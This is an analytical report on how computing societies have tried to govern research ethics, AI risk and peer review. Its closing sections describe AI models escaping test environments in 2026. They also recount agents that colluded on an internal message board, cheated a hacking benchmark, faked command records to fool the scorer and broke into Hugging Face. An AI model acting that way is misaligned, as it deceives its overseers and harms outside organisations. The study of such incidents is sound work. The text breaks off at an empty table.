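Scandal clearly caused some of the new procedures. IEEE S&P announced its ethics committee in the same statement in which it admitted mishandling the "hypocrite commits" paper, and nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed named that paper when explaining why conferences took up ethics. The design, however, came from machine learning. IEEE S&P wrote that it was following conferences in that field, such as ICLR, which had recently introduced ethics review.

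The change began before the two scandals. The Menlo Report and USENIX's first sentence on ethics both preceded Encore, and ethics vocabulary was already becoming more common in the early 2010s. The arguments over botnets and leaked data are a more likely origin. One senior researcher called the hypocrite commits paper only "a catalyst" and gave more weight to society's growing concern with ethics after the COVID pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests. The growth in submissions also mattered. Programme committees were once small enough to discuss every paper in one room, but submissions have more than doubled since 2020, and informal discussion no longer works.

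The evidence that rules changed what authors wrote before 2025 is weak. Hantke and colleagues graphed the use of the vocabulary over time, marked when the Menlo Report was published and when each conference first mentioned ethics, and found no clear change in the trend after either. IEEE S&P and CCS both first mentioned ethics in 2017, yet their shares in 2024 were 23.0 and 16.5 percent. Rules might have had an effect that took years to appear, but wider opinion and the growth of research on human users could also explain the rise.

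USENIX's requirement is a better test, because the other three conferences did not introduce one in the same year. Researchers could compare papers from USENIX Security and NDSS before and after 2025, and count how many described a safer experiment or an earlier report to a manufacturer. They would have to focus on the first year or so, because the rules are already spreading. CCS adopted USENIX's ethics policy as its guide to community standards for 2026.

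## What have society panels, standards and statements done about advanced AI?

Conference rules deal with one paper or experiment at a time, which Shevlane thought was often the wrong scale for judging AI's effects. A society can also try to influence a whole field by convening a panel, writing a standard or making a public statement, and AAAI, IEEE and ACM have each tried at least one of these with AI.

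### AAAI's panel of 2008 to 2009

In 2008 AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel, which included 23 other researchers. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

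The panel split into three subgroups, which held discussions by email and telephone for several months before a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009. That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the findings in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

The subgroup on pace and control examined the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It still favoured more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do.

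The subgroup on shorter-term challenges discussed privacy, AI systems that can explain their reasoning, and ways to pass control between people and machines. Its members also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns. They knew of no such attack, but wanted researchers to develop defences before one happened. The subgroup on ethics and law considered who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage, and how people might respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

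The panel suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It wanted people to pay more attention to AI's benefits and to problems that researchers could already work on.

The panel's scepticism was reasonable in 2009, when AI researchers called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Its advice to reassure the public is harder to defend. Some panellists thought researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion properly, and that technical work would help show how likely one was. Until somebody did that work, the panel could honestly say it saw no sign of the danger, but it had little basis for saying the danger was unlikely ever to arise.

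AI researchers also had an interest in keeping the public calm. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, later asked whether premature anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or stop important research. The worry is legitimate, but it gives a panel made up almost entirely of AI researchers a reason to prefer a comforting answer.

The panel's final report seems never to have appeared. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel still had only the chairs' interim report, slides from a conference briefing and a link to a newspaper article. The interim report includes no guidelines for research and no policies for autonomous systems, although AAAI had asked the panel to consider both.

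### Why 1975 was different

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its history. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met there to discuss recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. They feared that a common laboratory bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus, escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and researchers had largely complied.

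At the meeting, the biologists agreed to resume most of the work under containment. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and chose precautions for each level, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines based on these principles, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grant. The voluntary pause had led to binding rules within two years, although they did not cover companies that used only their own money.

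Horvitz and Selman thought their situation was very different from that of the biologists, who had needed to respond urgently to a fast series of discoveries, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Some panellists believed that the sense of urgency came mainly from non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman mentioned a book and a forthcoming film about a technological "singularity".

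Selman gave two further reasons in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and containment greatly reduced that risk. He wrote that AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, because they already had other uses. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them.

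### How opinion shifted

Selman also described how researchers' views had changed. In 2009 most of the panel saw no great urgency and thought outsiders' warnings were too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main reason was that machines had begun to recognise images and sounds after more than 50 years of attempts. Companies such as Google and Facebook were also investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

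Much of this progress came from neural networks, and Selman acknowledged that researchers had not predicted it. Many had moved away from neural networks before faster computers and more data made them work. The panel had wanted to convey experts' comfort to the public, but those experts had missed the development that later made many of them less comfortable. Selman wrote that there was still no consensus on what to do about it.

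Horvitz concluded from the AAAI study that many of its questions were too large for one panel. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Every five years a standing committee recruits a new panel, which works for about a year and publishes its assessment. Horvitz's suggested topics included loss of control and the criminal uses of AI that the AAAI panel had foreseen. The first Stanford panel, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Its chair, Peter Stone, had also been on the AAAI panel.

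Stanford's panels report every five years, which is better than a single report because later panels can correct earlier ones. But AI can change a lot in five years, and the panels can only advise.

### AAAI's panel of 2025

AAAI's next large study began in 2024, when AAAI president Francesca Rossi of IBM selected 24 experienced researchers. Seven of them, including Horvitz and Selman, had been on the earlier panel. The group held monthly calls and one full-day meeting, and AAAI (2025) published the results the following March, with chapters on 17 topics from robotics to geopolitics.

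The chapter on ethics and safety is much less reassuring than the 2009 report. Its chairs, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, describe loss of control as the most prominent long-term concern. They explain that objectives are hard to specify correctly, so a very capable system might pursue a goal that people did not intend. It might also resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and acquires resources. They call existing methods of aligning AI with human wishes "extremely brittle".

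Conitzer and Russell also explain why AI researchers were slow to discuss such risks. The field had lost funding and respect by repeatedly promising too much, so its members learned not to speculate about the future. This habit protected their reputation, but it left philosophers and other outsiders to do most of the thinking about advanced AI.

The chapter ends mostly with questions rather than proposed rules. Conitzer and Russell ask whether ethics boards should review AI research, including the training of models on the whole web. They also ask whether conferences should train reviewers to recognise ethical concerns and judge impact statements consistently. AAAI could answer that last question by testing such training on some of its reviewers.

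### What AAAI's survey found

About two thirds of the 475 people who answered AAAI's survey were academics, and a fifth were company researchers. AAAI's *AI Action Plan RFI Response* puts the association's membership at over 8,000, so even if every respondent was a member, fewer than 6 percent of members took part. Respondents chose which topics to answer. The percentages in the ethics and safety chapter almost exactly match whole numbers of people out of 160, so only about a third of respondents seem to have answered those questions.

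In that group, 75 percent named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge and 59 percent named privacy. When asked how to make AI safer, 74 percent supported education, 72 percent technical research and 61 percent regulation. One respondent was frustrated that graduating students did "exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

In the survey's best-known result, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Seventy percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 percent thought any AGI built by a private company should be under public control. When asked to choose between priorities, 77 percent preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of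 risks and benefits, and 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

These answers are compatible. Someone who thinks AGI is far away has little reason to support a pause, and can favour public control because they would have to give up nothing for years. AAAI can therefore learn little from the survey about what its members would accept if they thought AGI was close.

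### How the panels' expectations compare with 2026

By late 2026, AI systems often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI also wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research. This is a step towards the process the 2009 panel doubted, in which computers help to design more intelligent successors, though it is not an intelligence explosion. The panel's warning about malicious software was much better. It also sensibly called for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, a problem researchers still have not solved.

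It is harder to say whether the 76 percent were wrong in 2025. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. Companies have also improved their models with new training methods as well as greater scale, so a sceptic could say that the old approaches alone did not produce the gains. But some related opinions now look mistaken. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that some respondents saw signs of stagnation, including the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and more capable models followed.

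About 62 percent of respondents also thought human-level reasoning would require AI systems built at least half from symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic. In the mathematical results of 2026, large neural networks found most of the arguments, while symbolic software mainly checked the proofs.

AAAI's experts underestimated the pace of progress at least twice. Two cases don't establish a general rule, and experts in the 1960s expected faster progress than occurred. But a society that waits until its members agree that a danger is near is likely to act late, particularly when precautions take years to develop.

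The 2025 panel has led mainly to more discussion. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a series of video conversations about selected chapters, beginning with AGI. Stanford's study also continues, and AIhub announced the study's latest five-yearly report in November 2026.

### IEEE's ethics standards

In 2016 IEEE started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, whose volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide meant to help engineers build AI. IEEE published drafts in 2016 and 2017 and a full edition in 2019. The guide's eight general principles include human rights, transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse. Both drafts had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but the 2019 edition has no such chapter.

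Principles this broad are hard to apply, so IEEE also began a series of standards numbered from 7000. Some cover a single subject, such as transparency, algorithmic bias or the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. The first, IEEE 7000, came out in 2021 and describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a product. Suppose the student with the voice imitation program founds a company to sell it. Under the standard, her team would do roughly the following:

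1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how people would use the program and identifies everyone it might affect, including people who never use it but might receive fraudulent calls.
2. **Identify values.** The team asks those people, or others who can represent them, about the program's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might violate. It ranks the values at stake, such as privacy and trust, and records them.
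3. **Write requirements.** The team turns each important value into something the program must do. To protect privacy, for example, the program might have to confirm a speaker's consent before it accepts a recording.
4. **Design for the risks.** The team works out how the program could fail to meet each requirement, chooses safeguards and checks that they work.
5. **Share information.** Throughout the project, the team keeps records and tells the people affected what it has decided and why.

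This process demands much more than writing an impact statement. It starts while the team can still change the program, and anyone with access to the records can trace a feature back to the harm it is meant to prevent. A company that followed it carefully would probably change its methods as well as its wording. But IEEE does not decide how much risk is acceptable, so the student's company could complete every step and still sell a program that criminals find useful.

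Little is known about how many companies use IEEE 7000, and IEEE does not appear to publish a count. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adopted the standard in 2022, and IEEE made it free to read in 2023. Both steps made it easier to use. However, the AAAI panel's chapter on evaluation lists three notable frameworks for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, and the absence of IEEE's is a discouraging sign.

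One of the three is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Companies can pay an outside auditor to certify them under it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Certification helps a company whose business customers ask for evidence of good management. This incentive is a weaker version of the one that made Wi-Fi successful, and it rewards orderly procedures more directly than safe research.

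Law could give a standard more force. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that follow officially recognised standards are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But the European Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards. Their committees can borrow ideas from IEEE, but following IEEE 7000 does not give a company the same legal protection.

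### Policy statements

Societies can publish a statement much faster than a standard. In June 2020, ACM's U.S. technology policy committee called on governments and companies to immediately suspend their use of facial recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's rights. The committee argued that the technology was often biased, especially against some ethnic groups, and could cause severe injuries.

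The ACM committee's call for a halt to the use of facial recognition was unusually firm for a computing society, but it probably had little independent effect. Earlier that month, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM had announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended or ruled out sales to American police. ACM may have helped legislators who wanted technical support for a ban. But the call did not cover research, so scientists could continue to publish on facial recognition, including at ACM's own conferences.

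AAAI's leaders have been more cautious. In April 2023, two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, AAAI published a letter from 19 of its current, past and incoming presidents. They acknowledged that AI could make errors, threaten privacy and help criminals, and encouraged AAAI and its members to do more work on safety. They asked companies to be open about their technology and safety efforts, but did not support a pause or mention extinction or loss of control.

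The presidents also suggested bringing ethics and responsibility into the main conferences. AAAI's conference already had a special track for papers on safe and robust AI, and it added one on alignment for 2025. Special tracks don't prohibit any research, but they give researchers another place to publish safety work and may persuade students that safety is a sensible career choice. They are among the few measures that could influence which projects people choose, although nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

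In its 2025 submission to the American government, AAAI asked for more research money, wider international cooperation and incentives to release AI advances openly. It also asked for a bigger budget for the government's AI Safety Institute and 10 percent more staff there each year. It added that requirements for developers should not be "unnecessarily burdensome". Within three months the government had renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". AAAI did not suggest any limits on what its own members might do with the research money, though it is reasonable for a scientific society to ask for funding.

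ACM has since turned to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files without approval for each step. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a brief from ACM's Technology Policy Council. The brief cites a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48 percent of whom said they were already adopting or deploying agents. It identifies four gaps in accountability and finds that neither the White House's policy framework of March 2026 nor guidance published in May by six national cybersecurity agencies fully resolves the problem. The brief only informs lawmakers and places no duty on researchers.

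### The containment letter of October 2026

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. ACM, IEEE and AAAI do not appear to have made public statements about these break-ins. Scientists instead organised a response as individuals, and 420 signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Many others are computer security specialists. Another signatory, Thomas Dietterich, was on both AAAI panels.

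The signatories see the break-ins partly as a failure of alignment, because the models did things their developers had not predicted, and partly as a lapse in ordinary security. They make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should immediately adopt much stronger containment. At first, they should disconnect these models from the internet by default.
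- An international body should set standards for alignment and for forms of containment that allow some internet access. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

These recommendations are closer to the biologists' approach in 1975 than anything AAAI's panels proposed. Selman had said that containment could greatly reduce the risks of recombinant DNA experiments but had suggested no equivalent for AI. A model that can break into computers is dangerous while researchers are testing it, much like a bacterium that might escape from a laboratory, and disconnecting the model from the internet works like a sealed cabinet. The signatories also want a model's freedom to depend on how well people can predict its behaviour, as the biologists matched their precautions to the estimated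 risk.

Containment has two drawbacks. A disconnected model cannot search the web or use online services, so developers would learn less about how it behaves in normal use. Containment also does not protect against a model that is safe during testing but dangerous after release. The signatories accept the first problem, so they want the new body to develop alternatives to complete disconnection. Their letter addresses the second less directly.

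Making anyone comply is the greater difficulty. Some of the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were postponing their own experiments, and NIH could later enforce the rules through its grants. Most of the 2026 signatories work at universities and research institutes, while the most capable models belong to companies that do not depend on government grants. Governments would have to create the proposed international body and give it power.

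So far, none of these panels, standards and statements has led to a rule that binds AI researchers. The October letter is too recent to judge, but conferences could enforce part of it without waiting for governments. USENIX Security already rejects papers that don't discuss ethics adequately, so it could also reject papers on experiments with hacking agents unless the researchers had contained the agents properly. Such a rule would not cover tests that a company did not publish.

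## Where have society rules changed research habits, and why there?

The rule most likely to have changed what computing researchers do, as well as what they write, is about sharing code. Researchers often can't repeat others' machine-learning experiments, which should be easy to rerun on a computer, because the authors have left out details or kept their programs private. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme that NeurIPS started in 2019 to deal with this problem.

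### Sharing code

NeurIPS asked authors to release their code, made them fill in a checklist about their methods, and invited outsiders to repeat the experiments in accepted papers. It expected code from accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, but did not require it, and authors could wait until the final version to submit it. This accommodated people who had objected that their data was confidential or their software proprietary.

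By the final version, 74.4 percent of papers came with code, up from less than 50 percent in 2018. Company researchers tended to release their code only after acceptance. Releasing code is a change of procedure, the second of the four levels, and this change took about a year.

The NeurIPS policy may not deserve all the credit. At ICML, which had a policy with different wording, 67 percent of papers had code in the same year. Both conferences may have persuaded their authors, or researchers across the field may already have been sharing code more often. The NeurIPS figures are also partly self-reported. About 40 percent of authors said they had provided code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 percent of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Pineau and colleagues, reporting on their own programme, wrote that they had no conclusive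 evidence that it improved the research.

Authors also had good reason to release code whatever the policy. When NeurIPS surveyed its reviewers, they reported in 5,298 responses that code had been available, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had been useful. In another 3,881, they had no code but wanted it. Papers with code received higher scores, although this may be because careful researchers both write better papers and share more code.

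There is less evidence that the checklist changed anything. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the answers useful. Authors said they had clearly defined the statistics they reported in 87 percent of submissions, yet they answered in 36 percent that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, did not apply. That seems a high share for a field that relies heavily on experiments. People at 73 institutions responded to the invitation to outsiders by signing up to repeat 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, many of them for a university course.

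Sharing code and data is the habit that NeurIPS has most visibly encouraged, but researchers with dangerous results sometimes have to resist it. If the student with the voice imitation program follows the general expectation and publishes her code, she also gives it to fraudsters. By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had one question about open access to data and code and another about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. She could answer "no" to the question about access and explain that she withheld the code as a safeguard.

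### An AI assistant for the checklist

A reviewer can quickly see whether a paper links to its code, but someone has to compare most of the authors' checklist answers with the paper. In 2024 NeurIPS tried using a language model for this. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that checked the answer to each of the 15 questions against the paper and suggested improvements. Only the authors saw the results, and they could ignore them.

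Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, and 78 people answered a survey afterwards. More than 70 percent found it useful, and 35 named specific changes they would make. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate (20 of 52 respondents) and too strict (14). These people had volunteered for the trial, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, so the approval rate is probably higher than it would be among authors in general.

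The better evidence comes from 40 cases in which authors ran a paper through the assistant twice. Their checklist explanations were significantly longer the second time. This suggests that they took the feedback seriously, but it doesn't show that they changed the research. Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could get better marks by having an AI rewrite the explanations, without improving the research.

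Today's models would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did. They would still have only the paper to work from, so they could flag a missing mention of consent but could not verify that a team had obtained the consent it claimed. Automated feedback may still spread, because it requires little from the organisers. ACM's Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) offered its authors an optional automated review in 2026.

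### Datasets that stayed in use

A rule against harmful datasets should be fairly easy for a conference to enforce, because authors normally name the data they used. Three well-known withdrawals show that a lot can still go wrong.

DukeMTMC was a dataset of footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), the people filmed had not consented, and the dataset went offline on 2 June 2019 after a *Financial Times* report. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces, the same month. Tiny Images contained 80 million pictures for training programs to recognise objects. Its creators withdrew it after two researchers, Prabhu and Birhane, found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the creators' explanation that the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels,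 were so small that people could have trouble recognising their contents.

Researchers went on using the withdrawn data. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers connected with DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and an older face dataset. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises its finding that, months after withdrawal, the datasets had been used hundreds more times in published papers, and copies and modified versions were still easy to find. Software projects may have changed more. According to *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), an earlier study had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M, but a new search in December 2022 found only four. The two searches may have used different methods, so the true decline could be smaller.

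Some researchers may not have known that anything was wrong with the withdrawn datasets. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had retired MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", an explanation that gave no sign of a problem. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the creators of three of six prominent withdrawn datasets gave no reason, and that the field has no standard procedure for withdrawal.

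Other researchers knew that the data had been withdrawn but still had a use for it. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a workshop at a large computer vision conference in 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used that version to study how being in such a dataset affects people. The researchers knew that Microsoft had removed the original, but they wanted their experiment to resemble commercial practice. This use is defensible, and NeurIPS allows withdrawn data for audits and criticism. A more ordinary reason to use withdrawn data is that researchers need to test a new method and an older one on the same data to show that the new one is better.

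*Multimodal datasets* argues that withdrawing a dataset is often the easiest response to criticism but does little about the underlying problems, partly because outsiders then struggle to examine the data. It recommends a stricter licence for the dataset it examined, which would keep the data open to critics but would need someone to enforce it. Conferences are well placed to do this because they can search every submission for a dataset's name, as the NeurIPS chairs did in 2021. They would miss only modified versions with other names.

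Researchers may lose less by giving up such data than they think. *Training on Mass Surveillance Datasets Provides No Empirical Benefits*, by A Pranav and Anne Lauscher, appears in the proceedings of the 2026 conference on AI, ethics and society, which AAAI (2026) runs with ACM. If other researchers confirm the conclusion in its title, the main remaining reasons to use the data will be habit and the need for comparisons.

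### The Lena image

Since 1973, engineers have tested image-processing methods on a picture of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, cropped from a *Playboy* centrefold. Critics objected that its constant use made women feel unwelcome in the field, and Forsén asked for it to be retired. In 2024 the IEEE Computer Society banned it from new papers, a decision that Terry Benzel, its vice president for conferences, announced in an email reported by 404 Media. The ban now covers all of IEEE, and IEEE's *Improve Your Graphics* cites Forsén's wishes and the society's code of ethics.

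This is one of the few cases in which a society has cited its ethics code to refuse a whole category of papers. It is also about the easiest such rule to follow. Any reviewer who knows the picture can spot it, and an author can replace it with another photograph in minutes. IEEE has not published a count of papers that broke the rule, but there are probably few.

Even so, the ban came 51 years after engineers began using the picture, and several journals had discouraged or banned it before IEEE did. A rule that is very easy to follow and enforce can still take decades to adopt if a society's leaders do not feel much harmed by the practice.

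### When reviewing itself is in danger

Conferences have moved much faster against AI-written papers. STOC received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that authors can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or the solution. The organisers feared getting too many papers to discuss properly and having speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their results.

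STOC limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 conference and abolished anonymity. Authors must post their papers publicly, disclose substantial use of AI, and record a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. No computing conference in the earlier sections gave reviewers comparable power to reject a paper for a poor discussion of ethics.

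The rules did not keep submissions down. In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665, about twice the usual total and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the limit of five papers per author. But that limit does not restrict how many authors submit, and few people were likely to submit more than five papers anyway.

ICLR had a similar experience. For 2027 it allowed each author at most 20 papers, and only one if nobody on the paper was experienced enough to review. According to STOC's figures, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before. ICLR acknowledged that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded 20 papers in the previous year. It also worried that experienced researchers would lend their names to newcomers' papers to get around the one-paper limit. Such papers would appear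 to comply with the rule, so someone would have to tell the organisers about the arrangement.

NeurIPS went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026, the track's second year, the chairs required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. Authors also had to declare how they had used AI, and the chairs warned that they might reject papers that broke the rule.

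As far as the chairs could tell, many authors broke the rule anyway. NeurIPS (2026) reports that they checked 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and decided to reject 178 (18.4 percent) without review. For another 123, they asked for earlier drafts as proof that the authors had developed the content themselves. Twenty-two of the rejected papers had lower detector scores than the rest, but their authors had either declared that they used no AI or made no declaration.

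AI detectors can wrongly flag authors, so the chairs tested theirs first. Among 159 FAccT 2022 papers, all published before ChatGPT, it classified none as half or more AI-generated. In a second test, on ten passages, it flagged AI-written text but not proofreading or light editing. That is a small sample, and authors writing in a second language may have used AI more heavily for honest reasons. But the chairs set cautious thresholds and let authors respond in the less certain cases.

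NeurIPS also penalizes people who neglect their reviewing. In 2026, reviewers in the position paper track who miss their deadline can expect NeurIPS to withhold the reviews of their own papers, even papers in another track.

These conferences changed their rules from one year to the next, while the leading security conferences took ten years to cite the Menlo Report. One reason is that organisers suffer when they receive too many bad papers, whereas the harm from dangerous research mostly falls on strangers. Organisers can also count submissions more easily than they can judge a risk. Ethics review depends on the same volunteers and would fail along with the rest of peer review, so the organisers' priorities are not purely selfish.

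### What the successful rules have in common

Four features help explain which rules researchers follow: whether a breach is visible in the paper, whether compliance is easy, whether it helps the author, and whether the conference is certain to reject a paper that breaks the rule. The table compares seven rules, including two from earlier sections.

| Rule | Breach visible? | Cheap? | Helps the author? | Refusal certain? | What happened |
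|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release code (NeurIPS 2019) | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | 74% of papers had code |
| Discuss social impact, when optional (NeurIPS 2021) | Yes | Yes | Little | No | 33% of papers did |
| Include an ethics section (USENIX Security 2025) | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Rejections for breaking submission rules fell from 245 to 105 |
| Leave out the Lena image (IEEE) | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | No count |
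| Stop using withdrawn datasets | Usually | Sometimes | No | No | Hundreds of later uses |
| Write position papers without AI (NeurIPS 2026) | With a detector | No | No | No | 18% rejected, 13% questioned |
| Submit at most five papers (STOC 2027) | Yes | For most authors | No | Probably | Submissions doubled |

The comparison between code and social impact is the most useful because the same conference asked for both and made both voluntary. Most authors could write a paragraph on social impact in an hour or two, while preparing code for strangers usually takes much longer. Yet the share of papers with code was more than twice the share that discussed social impact. Authors seem willing to do much more work if they expect something in return, such as a better score or more people building on their research.

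The threat of rejection can make authors follow a rule that offers them nothing, as it did at USENIX Security, but they have to believe the threat. NeurIPS warned only that it "may" reject position papers written by AI, and many authors probably assumed that nobody could tell. The next year's submissions will be a better test, because authors now know that the chairs check and are willing to reject nearly a fifth of the papers.

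One weakness of this explanation is that the ratings in the table are judgements about seven cases whose results were already known, and it is easy to find a pattern in so few. The measure of change also differs between cases. A conference can count papers with code, but nobody has counted how many authors would have submitted a sixth paper to STOC.

### Cases that do not fit

The code policy succeeded even though NeurIPS never threatened to reject a paper over it, so a rule doesn't need all four features to succeed. A better explanation is that breaches must be visible and authors must either gain from complying or fear the consequences of not complying. It also helps if the rule is easy to follow, but this matters less.

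STOC's limit is a problem even for this version. Anyone can count an author's papers, and most authors presumably obeyed, but the conference still received twice as many submissions. The four features can at best predict whether people will follow a rule, not whether the rule will solve the problem it was written for. An ethics section copied from another paper can likewise satisfy a rule without solving the problem.

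Some security researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they had dropped risky ideas before starting work on them. Conference rules like those in the table don't explain this, because reviewers would never have known about the ideas and the researchers gave up possible publications. Most of the interviewees had learned their ethics informally, so a research community can evidently teach habits that its conferences cannot enforce. Teaching habits this way takes longer than introducing a rule, and nobody knows how many researchers it reaches.

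Most rules about dangerous research lack the features that make enforcement work. A reviewer may not be able to see that a method will help criminals, the author may lose a year's work by abandoning it, and whether anyone objects depends largely on who reads the paper. Societies can improve their chances by tying a broad duty to something a reviewer can check. Security conferences did this by asking authors whom they had told about a flaw and when. NeurIPS could similarly require authors to release high-risk models only on request, and reject any paper that links to an open download. The student with the voice imitation program could easily comply, and a reviewer could check with one click, but the rule would not stop her from building the program.

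## Does this record carry over to companies building frontier AI?

Most of what computing societies have tried works because researchers need something from a conference, a funder or a university, and a company that builds frontier AI may not need anything from them. Suppose the student with the voice imitation program finishes her doctorate and joins such a company. Her employer can announce her next program on its own website, sell it without explaining how it works, or use it only inside the company. It pays for its own research and can test the program for months before outsiders know it exists.

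### Which levers reach a company?

Peer review still reaches some company research, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Publishing helps researchers find their next job, so they have some reason to follow a conference's rules. But the company decides what to submit, and it has the least reason to submit commercially valuable or alarming results.

ACM could expel a member for breaking its code of ethics, but it has no such power over the member's employer. Many people contribute to a decision to train a large model, so it would also be hard to determine who had broken the code.

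Reviewing research before funding it, as Stanford does, works because the university can withhold the grant. A professional society could offer to review a company's plans in confidence, but it would have nothing to withhold if the company declined.

A professional society can address standards and public statements directly to companies. But customers who ask a company for a certificate of good management can hardly ask how it tests a model they have never heard of.

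### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack grew out of cheating on a test.

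The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and capture a "flag" to prove it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work separately. On 8 July, one agent concluded that it could not solve its exercise legitimately, and it set up a message board in a software store on OpenAI's internal network. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there and worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which allowed them to cheat on any exercise.

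The agents wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them for obvious cheating, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Some learned to fake command records. More than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained these fakes, though the ones investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and designed a malicious dataset that made the site's server return unrelated files. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

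The table sets the episode against the nearest rules of the computing societies.

| Stage | Nearest society rule | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
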